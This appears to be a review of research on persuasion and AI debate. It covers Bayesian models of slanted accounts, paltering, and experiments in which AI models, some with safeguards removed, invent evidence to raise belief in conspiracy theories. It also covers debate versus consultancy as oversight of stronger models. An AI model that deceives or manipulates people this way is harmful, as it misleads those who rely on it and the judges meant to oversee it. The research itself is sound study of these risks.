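*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a theory of how slanted accounts compete with accurate ones. In its model, everyone sees the same data, and advocates can only offer accounts of what the data mean. The audience adopts whichever account makes the data most probable. It doesn't come up with accounts of its own or allow for advocates having chosen theirs after seeing the data.

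The firm's record is an extreme case, since a firm with a constant 50% rate would produce it only once in 1,024 times, but milder cases are common. About 17% of the possible ten-year records fit "things improved after year five" better than they fit a constant rate, and another 17% fit "things got worse" better. An advocate who can choose the year has even more chances to find a pattern like this.

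### Fit and movement

An advocate can't simply offer the most flattering account, because the more an account changes the audience's mind, the less well it can fit the evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a broker selling an investment fund that had high returns last year. The customer thinks that 20% of such funds are good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns. Given these beliefs, the probability of high returns was 35%, and the fund now has a 43% chance of being good. She will buy only if that chance is at least 50%.

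The broker claims too much if he tells her that all good funds have high returns and no bad ones do. Only 20% of funds would then have high returns, because only 20% are good, so her own view explains high returns better. If he instead admits that about 19% of bad funds also have high returns, his account fits as well as hers, and the chance that the fund is good rises to 57%.

That is the most he can achieve. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is the old belief multiplied by the probability of the data if the fund is good, then divided by the overall probability of the data. Since no probability exceeds 1,

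new belief ≤ old belief ÷ fit of the account

and his account must fit at least as well as hers, so the limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 57%. If she thought only 10% of funds were good, her own account would fit at 30%, and he could never get her past 33%.

The same formula explains why the true account is less persuasive when data are noisy. The true account of a noisy process gives any particular record a low probability, so a rival account can easily fit the record better and has more scope to change beliefs. More data may not help. In simulations of a persuader who could pick out recent runs of results, longer records helped the persuader because they contained more runs to choose from. Full disclosure can also backfire in a model by Jain, in which one party provides data and a rival narrator interprets them.

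### Competing with a truth-teller

In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an entrepreneur whose chance of success is constant fails twice and then succeeds three times. The true account implies a 57% chance that her next venture succeeds. The account that "this time is different" implies 80% and fits her record five times better. If the investor is willing to consider any account, a persuader competing with the true one can convince the investor that the chance is 99%, by arguing that only the very best entrepreneurs start with exactly this pattern.

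An honest adviser who cares only that the investor ends up with the right belief can limit the damage by giving up on accuracy. Some false account will lead her to that belief while fitting 29 times better than the truth, and against that account the persuader can get her only to 76%. Similarly, Alice could say that the firm's first five products were bound to fail and the next five were bound to succeed, however good the firm was. The record then has a probability of 1 and gives no information about the future, so the investor stays at 1/2. A judge who goes by fit would therefore reward Alice for defending the right answer with a false account.

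Competition drives both sides towards accounts like this. If one advocate's account makes the data look surprising, the other can win with an account that makes them look less surprising. The process ends with accounts under which the past was inevitable, and an audience learns nothing from events it believes were inevitable. Schwartzstein and Sunderam proved that if one advocate wants the audience's estimate to be high, another wants it to be low, and the audience will consider any account, the only equilibrium leaves the audience with its original belief, like a jury that never heard the disputed evidence.

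In models where opponents disclose facts, competition often brings out the truth. Here it cancels the effect of the evidence, so the side the judge already favoured wins. That does no harm in the firm's case, because the investor started at 1/2, which is correct, but it would if the manager really had transformed the firm.

The result assumes an audience that will accept any interpretation, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call unrealistic. When audiences accept fewer interpretations, competition only partly cancels the effect of the evidence, and facts with a single possible reading still persuade. Rain would therefore help the builder who blames the gutter, because water dripping from a crack is much harder to reinterpret than a pattern of stains.

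### Advisers and investors

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory by pairing online participants as advisers and investors. Each pair saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive once. The adviser told the investor when the change happened and the success rate before and after it. The investor then estimated the current rate and earned more for accuracy. A third of the advisers earned more if the estimate was high, a third if it was low and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

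In the first version, with 360 people, advisers knew the true rates and date. In the second, with another 360, they knew only what the investors knew. In both versions, investors' estimates moved in the direction the advisers wanted. The second result is more surprising because the investors knew that their advisers had only the same ten results.

Advisers also adjusted the supporting details to fit the estimate they wanted. Those who wanted a high estimate claimed a higher current rate and a lower earlier one. For example, an adviser could date the change to year three instead of year six to credit the new chief executive with a run of good years.

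The second group then played five rounds in which investors chose between the human adviser's account and one from a computer program, without knowing which was which. In the first of these, the program gave the exact process that had generated the data. Investors chose the human's account 49% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random.

The exactly true account had no visible advantage, even though investors had a financial reason to pick the more accurate one. This doesn't show that dishonest advisers beat a true account half the time, because a third of the human advisers were trying to help, and all of them saw the program's account before writing their own. Ten results are also too few to identify the true process reliably.

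In the other four rounds, the program always gave the correct current rate, but it sometimes added the best-fitting date and earlier rate and sometimes random ones. The better-fitting details reduced the share of investors who chose the human's account by 7.8 percentage points. The correct claim was the same in both cases, so the extra support came from details the program had selected for fit. Advisers who faced a better-fitting rival also wrote better-fitting accounts, and those with a reason to mislead exaggerated less.

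Barron and Fries tried three ways of protecting investors, including revealing the adviser's incentive and asking investors for their own estimate first. None of the three brought the average investor closer to the truth.

### True descriptions that suggest a false cause

The advisers in that experiment could give a false date, so they were not limited to true statements. In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) showed people messages that described the data correctly and only hinted at a false cause. Participants saw a table of 16 equally common cases, decided how often to choose blue rather than green, and earned money when the outcome was "on".

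| Choice | Outcome | Symbol | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | On | Triangle | 4 |
| Blue | Off | Other | 4 |
| Green | On | Other | 4 |
| Green | Off | Other | 4 |

The choice of colour makes no difference, because the outcome is "on" half the time with either. Two messages contained correct descriptions but opposite advice. The advice in one was to choose blue more often, because the triangle appears only with blue and the outcome is always "on" when it appears. The advice in the other was to choose green, because blue always leads to "off" without a triangle.

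The first message misleads because the triangle depends on the outcome and doesn't cause it. Someone who thinks the triangle is a cause will reason that blue produces a triangle half the time, that a triangle guarantees "on", and that the outcome is "on" in a third of the cases without a triangle. This gives blue a success rate of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

Choosing each colour half the time earned the most on average. Among about 1,500 online participants, those who read the first message chose blue 18 percentage points more often than those who read the second. The results were similar for 103 university students in a laboratory.

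Charles and Kendall also gave some participants an accurate rival message, which summarised how often each colour led to "on" and recommended an even split. People who saw both this message and the one favouring blue ended up, on average, between the two recommendations. Asked how likely each explanation was, participants gave some weight to both in 92% of cases. This conflicts with the assumption that an audience adopts one account and drops the other. An accurate account may therefore weaken a slanted one without defeating it, which helps the true side little if the judge has to name a winner.

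The accurate summary was more effective when there was a real difference between the colours. In another set of tables, green led to "on" twice as often as blue. The message favouring blue still pulled people away from the best choice, but the researchers detected no clear effect of that message among attentive participants who also saw the summary.

Many people reached false conclusions without any help. Charles and Kendall asked 201 participants to write advice for others. For the table above, 37% gave sound advice and almost as many recommended one colour over the other. Most participants followed their own advice, so they need not have been trying to deceive anyone. A judge may likewise reach the slanted account before the advocate presents it.

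### What would the account have said of other data?

A skilled opponent might expose Bob by asking what he would have said if the firm's record had been different. If five successes had come first, he could have blamed the new manager for the decline. If the results had improved after year three, he might have found something else that happened that year to explain it. The record only weakly supports his account if he could have explained most other records equally well.

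Making Bob commit to an account before he sees the record limits the chance that it will fit much better than the true one. Suppose he had to write down a probability for every possible record in advance. The chance that his account would then fit the real record at least 77 times better than the true account is at most 1/77. His probabilities add up to at most 1, so the records to which he gives at least 77 times their true probability have a combined true probability of at most 1/77. This limit doesn't apply if he chooses his account after seeing the record.

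However, Bob must commit to a single account. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) describes a politician who tells voters before an election that the vote may be fair or may be rigged. If he wins, his supporters find it more plausible that the vote was fair, and if he loses, that it was rigged. Either result makes them more confident that he is the rightful winner. No single account could do this, because if a victory would raise their confidence, a defeat would have to lower it. The paper shows that a set of accounts can usually produce only some beliefs, but if there are only two possible truths and two possible results, and the audience starts at 50%, the persuader can produce any beliefs he likes.

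Bob can also fairly reply that he didn't make up the date, since the manager really did arrive after year five. But this reply is weaker if the firm also changed its supplier in year three and its offices in year seven, because he then had several events to choose from. The investor may not know about the other events, but an opponent who does can point them out.

### Waiting for new results

New data test an account more strictly, because nobody could have fitted the account to them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam ran this test on *Good to Great*, a 2001 business book by Jim Collins. Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what they had in common. On his data, the account in which the companies made a leap fitted eight times better than one in which their average return never changed. With nearly 20 more years of data, it fitted 25% worse.

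The book was still among the five best-selling business books in 2016–2017. Collins had answered earlier critics by arguing that the companies' habits were sound even if the companies later abandoned them, and new data can't refute an account that its author is allowed to revise.

The judge also has to use the new data in the right way, because new results can correct a forecast long before they discredit the account behind it. Suppose the firm launches 20 more products and ten succeed. Over all 30 results, Bob's account still fits nine times better than Alice's, because the five early failures remain unlikely at a constant rate of about 50%. But his forecast for the next product has fallen from 86% to 59%. If the investor scores only the 20 new results, using each account's forecast just before each result, Alice's fits eight times better.

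A judge who can't wait may be able to hold back part of the existing data until both debaters have committed to their accounts, or ask whether other firms improved after changing managers. Neither is possible when the event is unique and everyone has already seen all the evidence, as when historians argue about what caused a particular war. The tests also fail if an account is so vague that it fits every result equally well.

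### Penalising flexible accounts

The judge could instead demand more from accounts that can explain many different records. The comparison of fit already does this to some extent. After two failures, an account with one unknown success rate gives the record a probability of 1/3, while an account in which each venture has its own unknown rate gives it 1/4, because it spreads its probability over more possibilities. But the comparison doesn't penalise Bob for choosing the date of the change after seeing the results.

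The investor can correct for this by averaging over all nine points at which the change could have happened. The record then has a probability of about 1/212 under the account "something changed at some point". That is still more probable than under Alice's account, but by a factor of 13 rather than 77.

She also needs to consider how often firms really are transformed. If she thinks it happens to one firm in 20, the odds of a change are 13 × 1/19, which is a probability of about 41%, and Alice narrowly wins. If she thinks it's one in five, the probability is about 77% and Alice loses. She can't tell from the firm's own record which figure is right, but the debaters can bring evidence about other firms.

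With the right figure, the investor's probabilities would be correct on average, so about 41% of the firms she gives a 41% chance of having changed would really have changed. Alice could still lose this particular debate, because luck has made the firm's record look like that of a firm that had changed.

A penalty can also hurt the true side when the truth is complicated. Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that audiences who apply a stricter test to advocates with a known bias respond less to all data and can still be misled. If the new manager really had transformed the firm, an advocate who said so would be offering the more flexible account. An investor who required that account to fit 100 times better than a constant rate would reject it, even though it was true.

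## Are people easier to persuade of true claims than of false ones?

An honest debater's main protection is the chance to answer the opponent. But truth might also help an advocate who has no opponent, because true claims usually have better evidence behind them, or because people can often tell when someone is making things up. A researcher could test this by sending a single builder to each of many homeowners, with nobody there to contradict him. The builders would tell some homeowners the truth and mislead others, and the researcher would compare how much each group's beliefs changed. If the builders were equally persuasive with both groups, any truth advantage in a debate must come from having an opponent or from what the judge already knows.

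### For and against a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it by text with an AI model. The researchers included only people whose confidence was between 25 and 75, so that it had room to rise or fall. They randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. An automated check against web sources classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when the AI argued against a theory, it was nearly always arguing for the true position.

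Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was allowed to invent evidence. The model raised belief by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval includes a truth advantage of at most about one point.

Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o with its normal safeguards, and it still tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it, again not a significant difference. One participant was 49% confident at the start that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied some invented evidence.

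Large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, a difference not visible in the averages. In Study 1, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The AI made many people slightly more inclined to believe a theory, and talked a smaller number out of one almost completely. The other studies showed the same pattern. This may be because a false theory more often has a decisive argument against it than for it.

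Participants didn't seem to notice when the AI was misleading them. In the first two studies, those who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than did those who heard the case against it. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so an AI that argued against the theory was also contradicting them. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and kept only the conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, participants gave higher ratings to the AI that argued against the theory.

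### Only true statements

In Study 3, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. In all three studies, they also used a second AI that could search the web to check the first AI's factual claims.

| Study | Belief change, AI arguing for | Belief change, AI arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
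|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2: standard model | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3: told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction seems to have given the true side more than twice the effect of the false side. But in about 15% of the conversations where the AI had to argue for the theory, it didn't. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Without them, the average rise works out to about 7.8 points.

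Costello and colleagues therefore compared the conversations in which the AI did promote the theory with those in which it argued against theories it would have been willing to promote. The gap between the two sides shrank from 6.4 points to 3.1. So about half of the apparent advantage came from the AI's refusals to argue the false side, which have nothing to do with how persuasive the truth is. The remaining gap is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers treat all of Study 3 as exploratory because they hadn't preregistered it.

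An AI that mostly kept to true statements therefore still moved people toward the false belief by roughly 8 points, while the accurate case moved them away from it by roughly 11. The few remaining false claims don't seem to explain this, because belief in the theory still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of Study 3 conversations with the most accurate claims. The theory of competing interpretations would predict some such effect. But the rule did not affect both sides equally. Even when the AI did as instructed, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect when promoting a theory, while the researchers detected no loss of effect when it argued against one.

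### Paltering

Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying, where the statement is false, and from lying by omission, where the deceiver stays silent and leaves a false belief uncorrected. Suppose a buyer asks whether a car has ever had problems, and it has twice failed to start in the past year. A seller who palters would answer that it drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures paltering in language models as one of several kinds of misleading text.

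To compare paltering with lying, Rogers and colleagues had 80 students each play the owner of a piece of land. The land was worth over $60 million to a commercial developer but at most $44 million to someone building ordinary homes. The buyers, who were secretly working for the researchers, wanted it for commercial use. When the students asked about this directly, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered by saying, truthfully, that they had only ever developed residential property.

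Afterwards, 92% of the sellers who had heard the truth knew what the buyer planned, compared with 8% of those who had heard the misleading true statement and 3% of those who had heard the lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the misleading true statement and $45.2 million after the lie. The difference between the last two prices isn't statistically significant.

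The ban on falsehoods reduced GPT-4o's effect by a third but hindered the buyer little, because the sellers already knew that the buyer's firm built homes. One true remark was enough to confirm what they expected. Someone promoting a conspiracy theory needs evidence of a plot, and if there was no plot, there may be few true facts that suggest one. A ban on false statements probably helps the true side most when the false side has few true facts to use.

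Paltering also damages trust if the other person finds out. When the researchers revealed the buyer's plan, trust fell about as far after paltering as after a lie. But nobody discovers a successful deception during the conversation, so the risk of losing trust matters mainly to an advocate who expects to deal with the same judge again.

In a separate survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations. One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, was later accused of fabricating data in other work, which she denied. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page that records who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors say she was involved only in the survey of executives, and the fourth says he doesn't know.

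### Newer models and public statements

Study 4 by Costello and colleagues tested four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The models had their usual safeguards, and the researchers again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the four changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for either side. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3.

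The fourth, GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only about 21% of the conversations where it was told to. It argued against the theory in most of the rest, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. As in Study 3, the truth did better because the AI wouldn't argue for the false side. A debate needs someone to argue each side, so this advantage would disappear if the rules forced a model to defend its assigned answer, or if its developer had trained it to do so.

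Participants in Study 4 also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The true side had a clear advantage on this measure. Among people who heard the case against their theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2 points. Among those who heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, the share who would publicly support it rose by about 9 points, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini produced no detectable change. Even in conversations where the AI did as instructed, the case against shifted posts roughly three times as much as the case for.

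Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a judge who has to publish a verdict might be harder to mislead than one who decides in private. But people may also have been avoiding the embarrassment of supporting a conspiracy theory, whether or not it was true. The experiment included too few true theories to separate these explanations. A judge who worries about looking foolish would be hard to persuade of a true claim that sounds absurd.

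### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz questions avoid this difficulty because a wrong answer usually sounds as respectable as the right one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others exchanged messages with a persuader, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who was paid for succeeding. A second study used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

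| Persuader | Correct alone | Correct when persuader argued for right answer | Correct when persuader argued for wrong answer | Change in log-odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | +0.69 / −0.65 |
| Paid person | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | +0.41 / −0.35 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | +0.51 / −0.80 |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues caution that people who already get 70% right have less room to improve than to get worse. In log-odds, which partly adjust for this, Claude and the paid persuaders were about as effective in one direction as the other, but DeepSeek was still more effective at misleading people. Truth does better when the effect is measured as the share of answers that changed. Claude eliminated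 about 41% of the errors people made alone when it argued for the right answer, but only about 22% of their right answers when it argued for the wrong one. This could simply be because people who are wrong are less sure of themselves. None of the measures shows a large advantage for truth that holds for all three persuaders.

An adviser rewarded for winning agreement would have done better by telling the truth. Quiz takers chose the right answer 82.4% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 44.9% of the time when Claude argued for that one. If we treat these shares as the judge's probabilities, the agent score difference is log 0.824 − log 0.449, or about 0.61. Their unaided answers would have given log 0.702 − log 0.298, or about 0.86. The incentive for honesty came from what people already knew, and Claude's persuasiveness reduced it by more than a quarter.

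The advantage of true claims also seems to depend on what people already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 questions on which people in a preliminary test had scored 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Participants answered the questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI. True claims had an advantage of only about one point over false ones among people who had been 50% confident in their first answer, but about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. There was no advantage when the AI stated an answer without discussing it. Confident people who are right probably have good reasons to resist a false claim, and those who are wrong can be moved by better reasons, as in the experiments with the Linda puzzle. Someone who is guessing has little to compare the adviser's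 argument with.

The same people had trouble working out whether to trust the AI. If they learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers were better at this. Their willingness to follow Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but their willingness to follow its right advice did not fall significantly. They could sometimes catch Claude arguing for something false because they knew most of the answers, so people who know less about a subject, and need an expert more, are less able to do this.

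### More facts, but not truer ones

An advocate's accuracy may affect persuasion even if people can't tell which side is right. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines this through experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 AI models. An AI system checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them as accurate.

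The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. This instruction also made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The experiments suggest that more persuasive AI messages contained more errors because they made more claims, not because false claims are more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In Study 4 on conspiracy theories, Claude was likewise more persuasive than Gemini even though a smaller share of its claims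 for the theories were false (about 41%, compared with 89%).

This is only mildly reassuring because, although a liar may gain little from each lie, a true claim apparently persuades people little more than a plausible false one would. The study also concerned political opinions, such as whether to support a policy, where both sides usually have plenty of facts to cite, so it can't show whether the right answer to a factual question is easier to defend.

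In *Language models are persuasive*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford reads the results more hopefully. He argues that if AI models persuade people with evidence rather than psychological tricks, they have to work with the same facts as everyone else. He expects people to stop trusting models that keep getting things wrong, and thinks that anyone persuaded in one direction will probably hear from the other side too. The experiments by Jones and colleagues cast doubt on the first prediction in cases where people don't learn the right answers. None of these studies directly tested the second, which concerns what happens when advocates face opposition.

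### Adding an opponent

The closest thing to an opponent was the correction Costello and colleagues gave everyone who had heard the case for a theory. Participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 points in Study 2, leaving people 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemtrails ended at 10%.

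The correcting AI had advantages that no debater gets. It had read the whole conversation and the first AI's secret instructions, it came with a warning about the first AI, and nobody argued back. In Study 4, people who had heard the case against a theory also received a correction, and the effect of the original conversation survived. But the second AI was correcting false claims, not trying to win people back to the theory. A fair comparison would also give a dishonest advocate the last word against an honest one.

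True and false claims that persuade equally well without an opponent may not do so in a debate. In Study 2, nearly a quarter of the AI's claims in favour of a theory were false, compared with less than a twentieth of its claims against, so an honest opponent would have had far more to expose in the case for the theory. Study 3 suggests that the false side would lose about a third of its effect if exposure forced it to make only true statements. But a dishonest opponent could invent objections to the accurate case, and a judge who can't check facts during the conversation may not know which objections to believe. Adding a second advocate could therefore increase the truth's advantage or leave the judge more confused.

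A debate judge's task would also differ from that of the participants, who were talking to one apparently helpful AI and mostly had no particular reason to think about what a rival would say. A judge who knows that one of two advocates must be wrong may be more suspicious of both. Debate experiments can measure the effect of adding an opponent by comparing debate with consultancy on the same questions.

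Paltering would be harder for the opponent to counter than lying, because each of the advocate's statements is true. In the land sale, someone who knew the buyer's plan could have ended the deception in one sentence, while someone who knew only that the buyer had dodged the question could have told the seller to ask it again and insist on a yes or no.

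## Do judges choose the correct side more often after a debate?

To test the win-rate claim, researchers usually pair each right answer with a plausible wrong one, assign a debater to each, and count how often the judge picks correctly. The judge has to be weaker than the debaters in some way. Some researchers give a document only to the debaters, while others choose a less able judge, such as a layperson or a smaller AI model.

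The number of correct judgments after a debate means little without a comparison, because the judge might have done just as well alone. Some experiments compare debate with the judge's unaided answers. More compare it with consultancy, where the judge hears only one advocate.

### Why it is easy to beat a consultant

Researchers usually decide at random whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer. Suppose the homeowner can diagnose 70% of damp walls correctly on her own. If a consultant argues for the wrong cause half of the time and she always believes him, her accuracy falls to 50%. If she learned nothing from a debate and stayed at 70%, debate would still beat consultancy by 20 percentage points.

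In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. But it has a purpose, because it represents what Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of training on human ratings, where the rater can't tell true answers from false ones and the AI system learns only to sound truthful.

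Consultancy is in fact a fair comparison for the incentive claim. Let p(true) and p(false) again be an advocate's chances of success when arguing the true and the false answer. If the consultant argues each side half of the time, the judge's accuracy a is the average of p(true) and 1 − p(false), so

p(true) − p(false) = 2a − 1

When the debaters are equally skilled, p(true) is a and p(false) is 1 − a, which gives the same formula. In both cases, therefore, the reward for arguing the truth increases with accuracy. It doesn't follow that the judge would be better off with a debate than with no help, or with an adviser who is usually right.

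Debate also adds two things to consultancy, a second advocate and replies between the advocates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated the two by also testing "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a consultant for each side.

| Questions | One consultant | A consultant for each side | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
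| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Once the judge had heard both sides, debate's lead nearly disappeared on the easier questions and fell from 9 points to 3.7 on the harder ones. Much of the apparent benefit of refutation may just come from hearing a second side.

### Stories that the judge hasn't read

The early experiments with human judges used QuALITY, whose long passages are mostly science fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 writers to argue for assigned answers and to pick supporting quotations. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. The quotations made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

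The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, differences small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers graded a sample of the arguments, those for the right answer were better. This may not have helped judges because they could already see the best quotations from both sides and skim the story for themselves.

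Michael and colleagues didn't let their judges read the story. The debaters, most of them from a university debating team, could quote short extracts that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and stop at any time, with a small points penalty for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Because they hadn't read the story, most judges had started close to 50%, and both formats helped them a great deal.

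Some of that help came from the information in the debaters' quotations from the story. But debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultants, and judges still did better with debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges need fewer quotations because they trust a claim more when an informed opponent has failed to refute it.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or right after changing sides. Better play could have prevented many of these losses, which gives some support to the best-play claim. But the dishonest debaters may also have missed winning strategies, which Michael and colleagues point out are much harder to spot in a transcript.

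When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than the human debaters and often repeated itself. It also deceived judges in only 13% of its dishonest consultancies, compared with 40% for people. Khan and colleagues did find an advantage with AI debaters in 2024, again with the story hidden from the judge.

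### Nothing hidden from the judge

An AI system may be more capable than its judge, for example at mathematics, even when both can read the same documents. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested nine kinds of question, with AI models as both debaters and judges. In three, only the debaters had an article containing relevant information. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

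In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When only the debaters could read the article, judges also did better after a debate than by answering alone, though not better than when they could read the article themselves. Without this information gap, weaker judges did little or no better after a debate than by answering alone. The researchers suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so the models have had little training in judging debates.

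If that is the explanation, better-trained judges might show a larger gain. The alternative, which is less favorable to debate, is that the gain depends on what the judge has to do. In the hidden-story experiments, the judge may only have to read a genuine quotation to settle the matter. In a disagreement about a proof, the judge has to follow the correct debater's reasoning, and a debate doesn't necessarily make a weak judge able to do so.

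### Judges with opinions of their own

Judges who haven't read a story have no reason to prefer either answer to a question about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used judges with existing beliefs about the topic, 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges considered 121 claims that scientific papers supported or contradicted, for example that home-made cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o with reference material that the judges didn't have. The researchers also tested claims about the climate, but only with AI judges.

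Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Rahman and colleagues emphasise debate's 15-point advantage over consultancy among judges with mainstream views, but half of that advantage arose because consultancy made those judges less accurate. Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The sceptics had started nearly as accurate as the others (62.0% against 64.2%), so people's general outlook on the pandemic poorly predicted how accurately they judged particular claims.

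In consultancy, judges' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the consultant was right. Judges chose the correct answer in about 84% of sessions with a right consultant, which is better than after a debate, and in about 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If judges trusted every consultant as much as they did in this experiment, a consultant who was right about 70% of the time would have led them to the correct answer as often as debate did. Someone who only wants correct answers may therefore do better with one fairly reliable consultant than with two opposing debaters.

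The ranking is reversed for the incentive claim. By the formula above, an advocate in a debate was about 40 percentage points more likely to win on the true side than on the false side, while for a consultant the gap was only about 20 points. The difference would have been 26 points if an adviser had stated an answer without arguing for it and each judge had kept their first opinion, so debate increased the reward for honesty and consultancy reduced it.

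Changes of mind show the same thing more directly.

| Judge's confidence beforehand | Debate: wrong judges who became right | Debate: right judges who became wrong | Consultancy: wrong judges who became right | Consultancy: right judges who became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 61.5% | 11.8% | 53.6% | 40.7% |
| 40–70% | 50.0% | 20.2% | 46.5% | 35.6% |
| Above 70% | 33.3% | 13.1% | 41.9% | 26.7% |

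Consultants moved slightly more judges away from the right answer than towards it, because more judges started out right than wrong. Debate was about as good as consultancy at correcting mistaken judges. Its advantage came mainly from protecting judges who were already right, so an opponent seems to have been most useful for stopping a liar from misleading them.

### Concorde and the sceptics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, used less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion, lab-grown embryo models and mirror-image molecules. For each subject, the researchers wrote a broad truth and a broad falsehood, then ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. One broad falsehood was that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants believed the falsehood on their subject. The paper's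 five experiments had 507 participants in total, 172 of them in the main comparison. Each participant judged one debate or consultancy, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side.

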